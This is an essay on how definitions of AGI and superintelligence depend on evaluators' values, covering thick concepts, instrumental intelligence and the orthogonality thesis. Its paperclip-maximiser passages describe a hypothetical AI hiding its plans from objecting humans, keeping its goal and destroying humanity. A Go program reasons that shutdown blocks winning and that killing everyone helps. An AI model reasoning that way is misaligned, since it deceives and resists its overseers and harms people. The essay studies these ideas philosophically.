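# How definitions of general intelligence and superintelligence depend on the evaluator's values

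## What a judgement of machine intelligence consists of, and where values can enter

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with roughly human-level ability across a broad range of tasks. A superintelligence is one that far exceeds humans across a very broad range. Both definitions are loose because people disagree about the range and the level. To judge whether a particular machine qualifies, an evaluator has to decide which tasks to include, which humans to compare it with, and what would show that it has reached the required level. The evaluator may be a laboratory, a benchmark maker, a regulator, a party to a contract or an individual researcher.

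For a long time, little depended on whether a machine counted as artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser describes how the term moved from technical papers to guiding trillions of dollars in investment, while its meaning shifted. In September 2026, OpenAI said that AGI might have arrived or be close with its new model, Astra. Musser writes that machines met some older definitions several years ago but still lack faculties that other definitions treat as essential. People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived are applying different standards to the same machines, and they have reasons for the standards they choose. Part of the dispute is therefore about how far the judgement depends on what the evaluator cares about.

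### Where the terms and definitions came from

The idea of a machine cleverer than its makers is about as old as the electronic computer. The timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and a 1959 argument by the mathematician I. J. Good, who later named its conclusion the "intelligence explosion". *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that outdoes the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. A machine that surpassed people only at designing machines could start the same process, so someone who worries chiefly about the explosion might want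 to watch for that narrower machine.

The name AGI came later. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the provisional title "Real AI". They thought the title too controversial and asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel liked the echo of the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. But he also objected to the name because no real system is ever totally general and nobody has a very clear idea what intelligence is.

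Some years later Goertzel learned that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the phrase in 1997. Gubrud's paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, is about arms races, and its definition of AGI reflects that subject. His AGI rivals the human brain in complexity and speed, reasons with general knowledge, and is "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Gubrud did not require it to be conscious, or to have any competence irrelevant to its job, such as the ability to bring up a child, because he wanted to know when a state could run its mines, factories and battle plans without people who tire or refuse orders.

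Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to reach a definition free of any such purpose. They picked out ten definitions by psychologists, all of which describe an individual dealing with an external environment and succeeding there at some goal. The psychologists did not say what the goal should be. Most of them also stressed learning and adaptation, from which Legg and Hutter inferred that the environment must contain surprises. They built their own definition from these features. It is a reasonable distillation, though Legg and Hutter chose those ten definitions because they took a similar perspective, so some of the agreement was there from the start. They argue that most of the other definitions they discuss are compatible with theirs or merely move the problem elsewhere, as Lewis Terman's does by defining intelligence as the ability to think abstractly.

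The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most familiar definition of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and OpenAI defined AGI in its 2018 charter. The table quotes the four main definitions and marks the phrase in each that still needs interpretation.

| Source | Wording | Open phrase | What the evaluator must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" | "intellectual activities" | Which activities count as intellectual, and how far is "far" |
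| Legg and Hutter, 2007 | "achieve goals in a wide range of environments" | "wide range" | Which environments, and how much each one counts |
| Bostrom, 2014 | "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" | "of interest" | Whose interest, and how many exceptions "virtually" allows |
| OpenAI, 2018 | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | "economically valuable" | Which work has value, and "most" of it by what count |

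Of the four, Bostrom's phrase depends most openly on the evaluator, since a domain can only be of interest to someone. Legg and Hutter tried hardest to remove this dependence, with a formula that covers every computable environment and gives more weight to the simpler ones. OpenAI's wording has drawn the most criticism. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) call it perhaps the most explicit of all AGI definitions about its values, and repeat an objection by earlier writers that it treats other kinds of work as less valuable. That is a good objection to anyone who offers the charter's phrase as an account of intelligence. It has less force against a company that wants to know when its product will upset the labour market, because paid work is then the relevant measure. The phrase is still imprecise, because "most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages,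 and a machine might pass on one count and fail on another. OpenAI has also used a different definition. *Our vision for the future of AGI* explains the term as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither autonomy nor work.

### The decisions behind a verdict

The decathlon has the same structure in a simpler setting. Athletes compete in ten events, and because seconds can't be added to metres, officials use tables to turn each time, height and distance into points, and the highest total wins. Suppose one athlete is the better runner and another the better thrower. Their times and distances are measured, but which of them is "best" depends on the tables, and a table that gave somewhat more points for throwing could change the winner. Officials have replaced the tables several times. But an athlete who beats a rival in all ten events will outscore that rival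 under any table that awards more points for a better performance.

An evaluator makes six decisions when judging a machine's intelligence, and choosing a points table is only one of them. Psychologists faced all six in testing people and animals long before anyone tested a language model. Legg and Hutter describe most of that history.

1. The meaning of the word. Is a young child as intelligent as an adult? If intelligence is quickness in learning, perhaps so. If it is what a person can do today, plainly not.
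2. The tasks. David Wechsler thought that the first modern intelligence test, Alfred Binet's of 1905, leaned too heavily on verbal skill and so put deaf people, and people tested in a second language, at a disadvantage. He added non-verbal problems.
3. The human comparison. An IQ of 120 originally meant that a ten-year-old performed like a normal twelve-year-old; today it marks a position in a distribution with a mean of 100. Either way it compares a person with a group, and Terman had to revise Binet's test for the United States because the age norms of French children did not fit American ones. Musser quotes Goertzel calling the human level itself "an arbitrary point".
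4. The test conditions and the marking. Rats learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through other senses, so an experimenter who uses lights will meet a duller rat than one who uses odours. Nobody can tell the rat what the task is, either. It has to work that out from the rewards, and a rat that has misunderstood the task looks much like a rat that cannot do it.
5. The combination of scores. Cultures prize different abilities, and Legg and Hutter call the problem of weighting performance in different areas "fundamental". They expected to meet it again in their own formula.
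6. The evidence required. Testers faced with large numbers of army recruits may accept a cheaper written test that makes more mistakes. Whoever declares that a machine has reached AGI also accepts some chance of being wrong, and has to judge whether a false announcement would do more harm than a late one.

The decisions depend on one another. An evaluator who defines intelligence as learning quickly will want unfamiliar tasks, and will score how much practice a system needed as well as whether it succeeded. One who cares about present ability can use an ordinary exam. Two evaluators can therefore disagree at the first decision, about what intelligence is, and never notice, because their later disagreements look like technical disputes about test design.

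### Three kinds of value

"Values" covers a good deal here, and arguments about AGI often go wrong by sliding from one sense of the word to another.

Scientists prefer theories and measures that are simple, precise, repeatable and predictive. These preferences are values because they guide choices that the data alone do not settle, but a person can hold them without any view about how people ought to live. Legg and Hutter state theirs openly. They want a definition that is formal, objective, usable as a test and independent of any particular senses, goals or hardware.

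Other interests in machine intelligence are practical or commercial. A company wants to know what it can sell, an employer wants to know which jobs a machine can take over, and military planners want to know whether a factory can run without workers. Gubrud's definition and the one in OpenAI's charter both start from such interests, but both also reflect a moral concern. Gubrud feared a war, and OpenAI promises benefits for all of humanity in its charter.

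Moral and political values concern who gains and loses, whose work gets recognition, and which machines people should build. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are referring to these values when they describe intelligence as "value-laden". They say that political, social and ethical values can and should shape what people mean by intelligence.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between the scientific, engineering and societal merits of a research goal. One decision can serve several of these at once. Wechsler objected to verbal questions as both inaccurate and unfair, since a verbal test gives a clever deaf person a misleadingly low score.

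The distinction matters most when somebody accuses a definition of hidden bias. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter's measure, universal intelligence, as an example of presuming neutrality, because Legg and Hutter did not examine the societal goals built into it. Legg and Hutter did make choices, but a preference for simple and general definitions is on its face a scientific value. To show that the preference is also political, a critic has to show that it favours some people's abilities or purposes over others', and that a different choice would not. Critics can sometimes show this, but pointing out that a choice was made is not enough.

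For the same reason, *Unsocial Intelligence* goes too far in saying that people lack an agreed definition of intelligence because their values conflict, which is only one of several causes. People with the same politics can disagree about the child and the adult, and Legg and Hutter's argument on this point doesn't rely on any moral view. They reason that solving a hard problem at once may only reflect experience, while solving it eventually may only require trying a vast number of answers, so intelligence must lie in learning as quickly as the problem allows. A reader who rejects this argument would have to dispute what the word "intelligence" means.

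### Three claims of rising strength

The claim that a judgement of intelligence depends on values can mean any of three things, and evidence for the weakest gives little support to the strongest.

The weakest claim is that evaluators' values determine which question they ask, but not the answer. OpenAI cares about the economy, so it asks about paid work. Once it has fixed the list of jobs, the workers to compare with, the scoring method and the way scores are combined, whether a given machine outperforms those workers is a matter of fact. A trade union that thought the question a bad one could rerun the test and would have to accept the result. Similarly, taste and tradition explain why the decathlon includes a pole vault, but they don't affect whether an athlete clears the bar. Values can play this role without making measurement less objective, and every science needs such choices, because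 researchers study what interests them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticise definitions that are treated as neutral, but they accept that people can adopt a standard to compare systems consistently without believing it is the only real or objective one.

A stronger claim is that values can reverse the answer. Two evaluators can ask the same question about the same results and reach opposite verdicts, because the wording is open to interpretation and each interprets it according to their own priorities. Musser provides material for an example. Breadth and level of ability are separate dimensions, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford prioritized breadth and announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived, because language models could do things nobody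 had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI research, could agree with Agüera y Arcas on every fact, but he still withholds the term because he thinks a truly intelligent system would not have to consume the whole internet to learn.

If both evaluators wrote out their standards in full, they would be answering different questions, and both could be right. Their verdicts conflict because they use the same word for different standards. The stronger claim, that values can reverse the answer, is therefore compatible with the weaker one, because a fully specified question has an objective answer but "Is it AGI?" is not fully specified. Values cannot reverse every comparison, though. If one system does at least as well as another on every task considered, and better on some, no weighting of those tasks can rank it lower. To overturn a particular verdict, a critic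 therefore needs two defensible standards that give opposite results on the actual scores.

The strongest claim is that the concept of intelligence is itself evaluative, so that calling something intelligent partly commends it, as calling it healthy does. Philosophers call such concepts thick. On this view, an evaluator who has specified every task, weight and threshold must still judge which abilities are worth having before calling the result a standard of *intelligence*. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept this claim. The main opposing view is the instrumental account, which defines intelligence as effectiveness at reaching goals, whatever the goals are. Its best-known version is Legg and Hutter's definition. Reversed verdicts cannot show which view is right, because they may also arise when a word is ambiguous between several plain descriptions and people choose one for commercial reasons.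 "General" seems to be such a word, since people can describe the breadth of a system's abilities without praising it.

### Turing on the observer's part

As early as 1948, Turing wrote that how far people regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing's properties. The passage appears under the heading "Intelligence as an emotional concept" in "Intelligent Machinery", a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. He added that people who can explain and predict the thing's behaviour, or who see little plan in it, feel little temptation to imagine intelligence there. So one man might consider an object intelligent and another might not, because "the second man would have found out the rules of its behaviour".

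Turing then described an experiment with three people, A, B and C. A and C are rather poor chess players. B operates a "paper machine", working through a written set of chess rules with pencil and paper, as a computer would. C plays from another room against either A or the paper machine, and may find it hard to tell which. Turing said that he had carried out an experiment of this kind. Elsewhere in the report he remarked that playing such a machine gives a definite feeling of "pitting one's wits against something alive". Two years later he replaced chess with open conversation in the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test.

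Most readers have taken Turing's test either as a definition, on which a machine that behaves intelligently is intelligent, or as a way of gathering evidence about processes inside the machine. Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, argues that Turing's 1948 passage counts against both readings, because if intelligence depends partly on the observer, neither behaviour nor inner workings can be enough for it. She adds that the game's design would be odd on the first reading, since the game tests whether an interrogator is fooled, and someone interested only in behaviour could just set the machine some problems. On her own reading, intelligence is a response-dependent concept, one that involves how observers respond under specified conditions. Just as a thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions, a computer is intelligent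 if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted game.

Turing may only have been describing when people *regard* a thing as intelligent, leaving open whether they are right. Proudfoot's case against this reading rests largely on the heading and on Turing's remark in the same report that the idea of intelligence is "emotional" rather than mathematical. In an earlier paper, *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, she concludes that for Turing there is no observer-independent fact about whether an entity is intelligent. The text supports her reading better than it supports the behaviourist one, but a few sentences in a technical report are weak evidence for so large a conclusion.

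Even on Proudfoot's reading, Turing's two men differ in what they know, and nothing in the passage suggests that they differ in what they value. Her examples of response-dependent concepts include colour, which is not evaluative, as well as beauty and goodness, which are. The judge's knowledge can still change the verdict. Turing asked for an average interrogator, which on Proudfoot's account excludes experts in AI, the people most likely to have found out the rules of the machine's behaviour.

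## Whether intelligence is itself an evaluative concept

Someone who calls a machine "intelligent" may only be reporting how it strikes a suitable observer, as when we call something "red". They may also be saying that the machine is doing well in some way that matters, as when we call something "healthy". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues take the second view. They treat intelligence as a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, and conclude that no definition of AGI can be free of political, social and ethical values.

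### The argument from thick concepts

Calling an act cruel condemns it but also describes it, since somebody must have suffered and somebody else must have been indifferent or pleased. Alexandrova and Fabian's *Democratising Measurement* uses a definition of such concepts that the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson published in 2002 and applied to intelligence. Under this definition, facts guide people in applying the concept, the concept "licenses normative inferences" (conclusions about what somebody ought to do), and interests and values determine which things fall under it. The paper's own example is well-being. Parents watch how a child behaves to see whether she is well, and what they see bears on what they should do next, but they can't say what being well is without some view of what is good for a child.

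Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make the same case for intelligence. Laid out in steps, with the assumptions it borrows from the wider literature, the argument runs:

1. To call behaviour intelligent is to describe it and also to judge it desirable.
2. Nobody can separate the description from the judgement and still have the same concept.
3. People's interests and values determine which behaviour falls under the concept.
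4. Anyone who defines or measures intelligence therefore builds ethical values into the definition and the method.
5. A definition of AGI has to say which abilities count and what good behaviour in a machine is, so the same holds for AGI.

In support, they cite, among other works, a 2020 paper by Stephen Cave on the value-laden history of the concept, and they recall the charges of racism and ableism against human intelligence tests. That history is a good reason to be wary of a new test, but it is weak evidence about what "intelligence" means. Slave traders priced people by age and strength, yet "strong" and "forty years old" are descriptions.

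### Praise, or a report that something works

A detective can call a fraud intelligent while wanting the fraudster in prison. She rates it above clumsier frauds because it achieves its purpose better, and she doesn't have to share that purpose. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel, whose account Alexandrova and Fabian discuss, drew a distinction that fits her case. Scientists *appraise* when they approve or disapprove of something in the light of an ideal. They *characterise* when they estimate how far something meets an agreed standard, as a vet does when reporting that an animal is anaemic. Nagel conceded that the two get mixed in practice, but he thought that a scientist could in principle characterise without appraising.

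The detective's case alone does not refute the thick-concept view. People can say that a soldier fought bravely for a vile cause, and most would agree that "bravely" still praises him. The detective may likewise admire the intelligence and deplore its use. A harder case for the view is a farmer who finds that the rats have learned to avoid his new poison. He can call them intelligent while feeling only irritation, and nobody would think he had misunderstood the word. We would be more puzzled by someone who called an act cruel without disapproving of it at all. Pekka Väyrynen holds that even the standard thick concepts are evaluative only pragmatically, through what speakers convey when they use them. This is plausible for intelligence, whether or not it is right about cruelty.

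In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) accepts that to call something intelligent is to give a "thick evaluation" of its behaviour in context. Yet he first describes general intelligence as flexible thinking that works across many domains, and only then asks whether it is worth having. Horseshoe crabs have lasted for over 450 million years without it, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, which already faces extinction risks of its own making. A defender of thick concepts can reply that kindness may also ruin the kind person and still be a virtue, but Klotz still identifies general intelligence by its description rather than by a judgement of its worth.

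Many plain descriptions support normative inferences. A sailor who wants to stay dry and learns that only one of two coats is waterproof has a reason to buy that one. People reason in the same way from "she is intelligent" to "we should hire her" when the job needs intelligence. Anderson's condition separates thick concepts from ordinary ones only if it requires the conclusion to follow without an added premise about what somebody wants. It is hard to find an inference from intelligence that meets this requirement. Even "it is more intelligent than we are, so we should take its advice" depends on the adviser wanting roughly what we want.

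### Whether the description can stand alone

Some philosophers think that thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate, cannot be separated into descriptive and evaluative parts. They expect that an outsider who cared nothing for human concerns could not correctly apply such a concept to new cases, even with a complete list of the things people already apply it to and a full description of each. They may be right about cruelty, since the outsider would have to see why a surgeon's cut differs from a torturer's. With intelligence, she could look for learning, success in unfamiliar conditions and the use of old knowledge in new places. The immune system would be a harder case, because it recognises new threats, remembers them and produces responses that work, yet few people call it intelligent. But the natural way to explain why they don't is to add a further description, for instance that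 it handles only one kind of problem. To show that intelligence is also inseparable from evaluation, these philosophers would need a case that no added description could explain.

Researchers can also decide to use the word "intelligence" without its evaluative part. Alexandrova and Fabian list this among the strategies open to anyone who studies a thick concept, and compare it with what economists did to "cost of living". Similarly, once physicists could do so much with Newton's concept of mass, it stopped mattering whether it was quite what people had meant by "mass". Alexandrova and Fabian observe that well-being researchers rarely do this openly, by writing that it does not matter whether life satisfaction is really well-being. Researchers on machine intelligence do write such things, and most of the definitions in the rest of this section openly take this approach.

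Once "intelligence" has a technical definition, it no longer supports the inferences people draw from the ordinary word. A company may stipulate that "intelligence" means a score on forty tests, and this does no harm within its own reports. But when it tells the public that it has built something more intelligent than a person, readers will draw conclusions about trust and authority that the tests don't support. The technical and ordinary senses can be kept separate, but this is easier in academic discussion than in public announcements.

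### Interests and values

A substance is poisonous only in relation to some organism, and people distinguish poisons from foods because they want to stay alive. The concept of poison is therefore relative to an interest. But a toxicologist's values do not affect whether arsenic is poisonous to humans, and a murderer and his victim would classify it the same way. So a concept can be relative to an interest without being laden with ethical values.

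"Weed" is a different sort of word. A gardener who wants a lawn counts dandelions as weeds, but a beekeeper may not, and an official writing a weed-control order must side with one of them. "Intelligence" resembles both words. Almost everyone who wants a standard of intelligence wants it to include learning and reasoning, whatever their politics, but people disagree about less central abilities. Gubrud left the ability to raise a child out of his definition of AGI because he was thinking about war. Someone thinking about childcare would be unlikely to leave it out.

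This supports a smaller conclusion than the one Blili-Hamelin and colleagues draw. Anyone who defines intelligence has to give some abilities priority over others, and that choice can be moral or political where people's interests conflict. It does not follow that every definition carries ethical values. The larger conclusion becomes true if "values" is defined broadly enough. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026), for example, defines values as "systematic preferences" and counts the price and bulk of a product among them. Every definition is value-laden in that sense, as are everyday decisions about what to buy.

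The larger conclusion would not make definitions of intelligence arbitrary either. In a later paper, Anderson complains that philosophers who analyse the role of values in science have mostly taken value judgements for granted, and she asks which facts count as evidence for them. The gardener who learns how much the local bees depend on dandelions may reasonably change her mind about the lawn. An evaluator who has given some ability a low priority can likewise learn that more depends on it than he thought.

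### Intelligence as skill at reaching goals

Legg and Hutter are not alone in holding the instrumental account. For the computer scientist Stuart Russell, too, an entity is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to get it what it wants, given what it has perceived. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, trace the idea to classical decision theory, in which a rational agent picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

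$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Here *o* runs over the possible outcomes, *P(o | a)* is the probability of an outcome if the agent takes action *a*, and *U(o)* is how much the agent wants that outcome. An agent that wants only paperclips will value a plan at 200 if it thinks the plan has a one-in-five chance of producing a thousand clips. It will prefer this plan to a safe one that produces 150, even if the risky plan also ruins a lake. On the instrumental account, intelligence is skill at estimating the probabilities and finding good actions to compare. It doesn't determine the utilities, so the same skill would serve an agent that wanted clean lakes instead.

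In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) set out the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. He allowed for exceptions, such as a very simple system that could not hold a very complicated goal, or an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis fits well with David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because then no amount of knowledge would give a machine better aims. Bostrom argued that the thesis could hold even if Hume is wrong and some beliefs do motivate action, because a strong enough standing desire might override those beliefs, or a very intelligent system might never acquire them.

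Bostrom defined intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general" and distinguished it from rationality, which some philosophers use as a "normatively thicker" word. His example comes from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom took no position on that and claimed only that such a man need not be unintelligent. He wanted a concept for predicting what powerful systems would do, and whether their aims are reasonable makes no difference for that purpose.

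Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that leaving goals out of a definition of intelligence is also a choice. Intelligence could include the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing, and machines with that ability could question their instructions. The researchers say the instrumental view can lead to machines that cannot object and that optimise whatever their designers want. They ask whether people want subservient machines or machines that help decide what is worth doing.

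Defining intelligence instrumentally is certainly a choice, but whether machines should be subservient is a question about what to build. A person can use the instrumental definition and still hope for machines that argue back, and Bostrom used it to warn people about machines with terrible goals. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would need to show that the definition leads engineers to build obedient machines. That may be true, but it is a claim about how engineers behave, and it does not show that "intelligence" has to include judgement about ends.

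### Accounts that include judgement about goals

Some writers think that intelligence must include the ability to judge what is valuable. *The Superwisdom Thesis*, an essay posted on an internet forum, puts this most bluntly. It calls the capacity to tell better from worse and valuable from worthless "definitional" of intelligence, and describes raw computing power with an arbitrary goal as only narrow optimisation on a superhuman scale. Müller and Cannon argue more carefully for a similar position. The usual argument that AI could destroy humanity has two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon accept both premises but deny that "intelligence" means the same in each. They think a machine would escape control because it had general intelligence, meaning the human kind and more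 of it, whereas the kind of intelligence that can go with any goal is instrumental.

Müller and Cannon use an army as an illustration. A foot soldier finds good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep asking what the problem is now, and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. Likewise, an adult playing chess with a small child may see that crushing the child is not the point of the game. Müller and Cannon argue that a machine must be able to step back like this to be dangerous, since a chess program that can only choose moves on the board threatens nobody. They imagine a hugely improved Go program that works out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. It seems arbitrary to assume that the same program would never conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go.

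Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that a superintelligent Go program could consider any thought that a human can, and that nobody needs to prevent this. It would not necessarily *accept* the thought, because intelligence includes not believing falsehoods. A more intelligent machine is less likely to conclude, for example, that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means bad for winning at Go, then "killing all humans is bad, other things being equal" is false, and the machine will recognise this. If "bad" means something independent of the machine's goal, such as a breach of the Ten Commandments, the machine may well agree that the killing is bad and do it anyway, because its goal is to win at Go.

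Dung argues in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* that a machine with a single final goal can know which goal is morally right without having a reason to adopt it. Any change of goal would be bad for the goal the machine already has, just as a change in my loyalties would be bad for my goal of having my football team win, because I might join the other side. Dung also considers evidence that intelligence and morality go together in humans, such as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's remark that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. This evidence would be encouraging if machines started out with roughly human motives and needed only to think them through.

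These replies are convincing against the claim that a reflective machine would *have* to improve its goals, but less so against Müller and Cannon's claim about the word "intelligence". Häggström says he would be hard-pressed to name any aspect of intelligence that does not serve some goal, and concludes that all intelligence is instrumental. But the general's judgement about which battle to fight also serves a goal, and Müller and Cannon can still say that it differs in kind from the soldier's skill.

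Two other authors largely keep the instrumental definition but argue that a machine could hardly satisfy it to a high degree without acquiring decent values. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, begins by arguing that any real goal is difficult to write into a program. A programmer who specifies "maximise paperclips" must still decide whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long that could never hold paper. No programmer can settle all such questions in advance, so the machine must learn what its goal is, and it can only do that by making its beliefs and provisional aims cohere. It will also see that no sharp line separates it from its future copies, which pursue its goals just as it pursues its makers' goals, and that its makers' goals are entangled with everyone else's. Petersen suggests that reasoning towards coherence among all of these is plausibly the same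 thing as ethical reasoning.

The weak step in Petersen's argument is the one from the machine back to its makers. Knowing why someone made you does not by itself give you a reason to want what they wanted. People understand that natural selection shaped them to reproduce, yet they use contraception. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, and he admits that the argument would not apply to a machine whose goal was simple enough to specify exactly, such as making clips of a given alloy, shape and size.

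Heylighen treats values as part of intelligence because an agent uses them to decide what to ignore. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a game of chess has some 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible courses, more than the number of particles in the universe, and the real world has far more possibilities than chess. An agent that tried to work out the consequences of everything would never act. Animals avoid this "frame problem" because evolution gave them fears and appetites that direct their attention to what is relevant. Language models avoid it, on his account, because they continue a text in ways that people would find plausible, and so absorb human values along with human knowledge. A model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production will therefore never propose human flesh as a raw material.

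Heylighen shows that a capable agent needs some way to tell what is relevant, but not that this filter has to be humane. Chess programs handle the huge number of possible moves by giving positions scores that reflect only the prospect of winning. A swindler can also be excellent at judging what is relevant. Heylighen's claim about language models is also a claim about how people have built them so far. He concedes that a developer could try to force one to pursue a single goal, though he predicts that the result would be less intelligent.

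### The paperclip maximiser under both accounts

Suppose somebody builds a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It outthinks every human institution and eventually turns the planet into paperclips. Two evaluators study its complete record. One holds the instrumental account, on which intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are. The other thinks intelligence includes judging whether a goal is worth having.

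| What the machine does | Verdict on the instrumental account | Verdict if intelligence includes judging goals |
|---|---|---|
| Invents a cheaper alloy for the wire | Intelligent | Intelligent |
| Foresees that people will object, and hides its plans | Intelligent | Skilful, in the service of a goal it should have dropped |
| Asks whether ecosystems matter more than paperclips, and keeps its goal because switching would mean fewer paperclips | Intelligent, since it compared the options correctly | Defective, since it let the goal under review act as judge |
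| Turns the last people into paperclips | Superintelligent, and now beyond doubt | Lacking something that most children have |

The third row follows Häggström's account of why the machine would keep its goal. It needs a criterion to decide whether another goal would be better, and its only criterion is the number of paperclips. He also describes a case in which it would change its goal. A stronger machine that cares about ecosystems offers to build a heap of paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, a Swedish mountain, if the paperclip maximiser adopts the same goal, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if the maximiser refuses. The maximiser calculates that accepting would lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites itself as a conservationist. It behaves admirably from then on, but it changed its goal to get more paperclips. The second evaluator could hardly count this as good judgement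 about ends, so on that evaluator's account the machine's reasons matter as well as its conduct.

Heylighen cites several critics of Bostrom's paperclip example who deny that reducing everything to a count of paperclips could be a sign of intelligence. Their disagreement with Bostrom may be about a fact, or it may be about what the word "intelligence" means.

The best argument that the two evaluators disagree only about a word is that they agree about everything in the record and would make the same predictions about what the machine will do next, so no further observation could decide between them. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, recommends the approach of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who said that when scientists replace a vague everyday concept with an exact one, the result is more or less satisfactory, never simply right or wrong. Carnap found that people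 who argued about "probability" often meant two different things, the degree to which evidence confirms a claim and the long-run frequency of an event, and he gave each its own label. Müller and Cannon similarly mark "superintelligent" with a *g* for general or an *i* for instrumental. The paperclip maximiser is superintelligent in the instrumental sense but not the general one. Once both evaluators have said so, they seem to have nothing left to argue about.

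The best case for "a fact" begins by questioning whether a superintelligence would keep a crude goal or succeed in pursuing it. Petersen thinks it possible, but less likely than not, that a superintelligence would outgrow such a goal while learning what the goal was. Heylighen thinks that a machine with one overriding goal would be overwhelmed by possibilities long before it conquered anything. Häggström and Dung expect a superintelligence to keep its final goal in most situations, and Bostrom thinks that a system with unreasonable aims could still be very powerful. They disagree about how machines would behave, and experiments on weaker machines could provide evidence. Moral philosophy might supply another fact. If there are objective moral truths, if any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and if nobody can fully grasp them without acting on them, then the paperclip maximiser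 has missed something real, as a machine that was bad at arithmetic would. Häggström calls this combination "the Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts it but gives it some probability, and admits that his defence of stable goals is partly circular because it assumes the Tall Order is false.

If we hold the machine's behaviour fixed, the stronger case is that the disagreement is about a word. The factual disagreements are about whether such a machine could exist, and anyone sure that it could not has no need to classify it. Even the existence of objective moral truths would not quite settle the matter, because one could still ask whether failing to recognise them is a lack of intelligence or of something else. Bostrom allows for this when he says that an agent might have flawless instrumental reason and lack whatever further faculty moral understanding requires.

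A choice between words can still matter a great deal. If a regulator wrote a safety rule for "superintelligent" systems and took the word to include good judgement about goals, the rule would exempt the paperclip maximiser, which it ought to cover. Bostrom defends the instrumental definition on similar grounds, arguing that questions about whether a system is rational or moral should not lead people to overlook very powerful systems that fail those tests. Somebody deciding whether to let a machine run a hospital, however, needs a definition that does include good judgement about goals, because a paperclip maximiser could meet the instrumental one. Each of them should pick the definition that suits the decision and say which one it is.

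### Definitions that try to do without evaluation

Some recent work tries to define intelligence in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's approval, for example by how a system is organised internally. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) proposes five conditions of this kind. The system must combine several senses through a body, have core directives that motivate it, build and revise its own structures of knowledge, contain many closely connected specialist parts, and have a layer that coordinates them. The paper adds a sixth property, interconnectedness, but has no independent measure of it. It acknowledges that the name "True Intelligence" is evaluative, "a flag planted in contested territory", but argues that the five conditions are not, because whether a system can revise a single structure of knowledge without retraining does not depend on whether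 anyone likes the result.

That is correct but incomplete, and it resembles the vet's report on the anaemic animal. Subasioglu and Subasioglu chose the five conditions from what psychologists and neuroscientists know about human thought. They say they are defining human-*like* intelligence, which works as ours does, rather than human-*level* intelligence, which achieves as much as ours by any means. A machine that solved every open problem in mathematics by a method unlike ours might meet none of the conditions. They define intelligence by its organisation partly because engineers can't learn what to build from a definition based on performance. That is a sensible practical reason, but an employer who wants the work done has little cause to share it. They call their definition a stipulation and leave open whether meeting all five conditions would be enough.

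Another way is to count. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, defines the intelligence density of a system *S* as

$$I(S) = \frac{\log N(S)}{C(S)}$$

where *N(S)* is the number of independent outputs that the system can produce and *C(S)* is the length of its full description in bits. Two outputs are independent if knowing one gives no shortcut to describing the other. A multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density is log₂ 100 divided by 700, or roughly 0.01, and a bigger table scores lower still. The rules of long multiplication fit into a short program whose length stays the same however large the numbers become. The number of answers grows without limit, the density grows with it, and Choi says that such a system *knows* multiplication where the table has merely memorised it.

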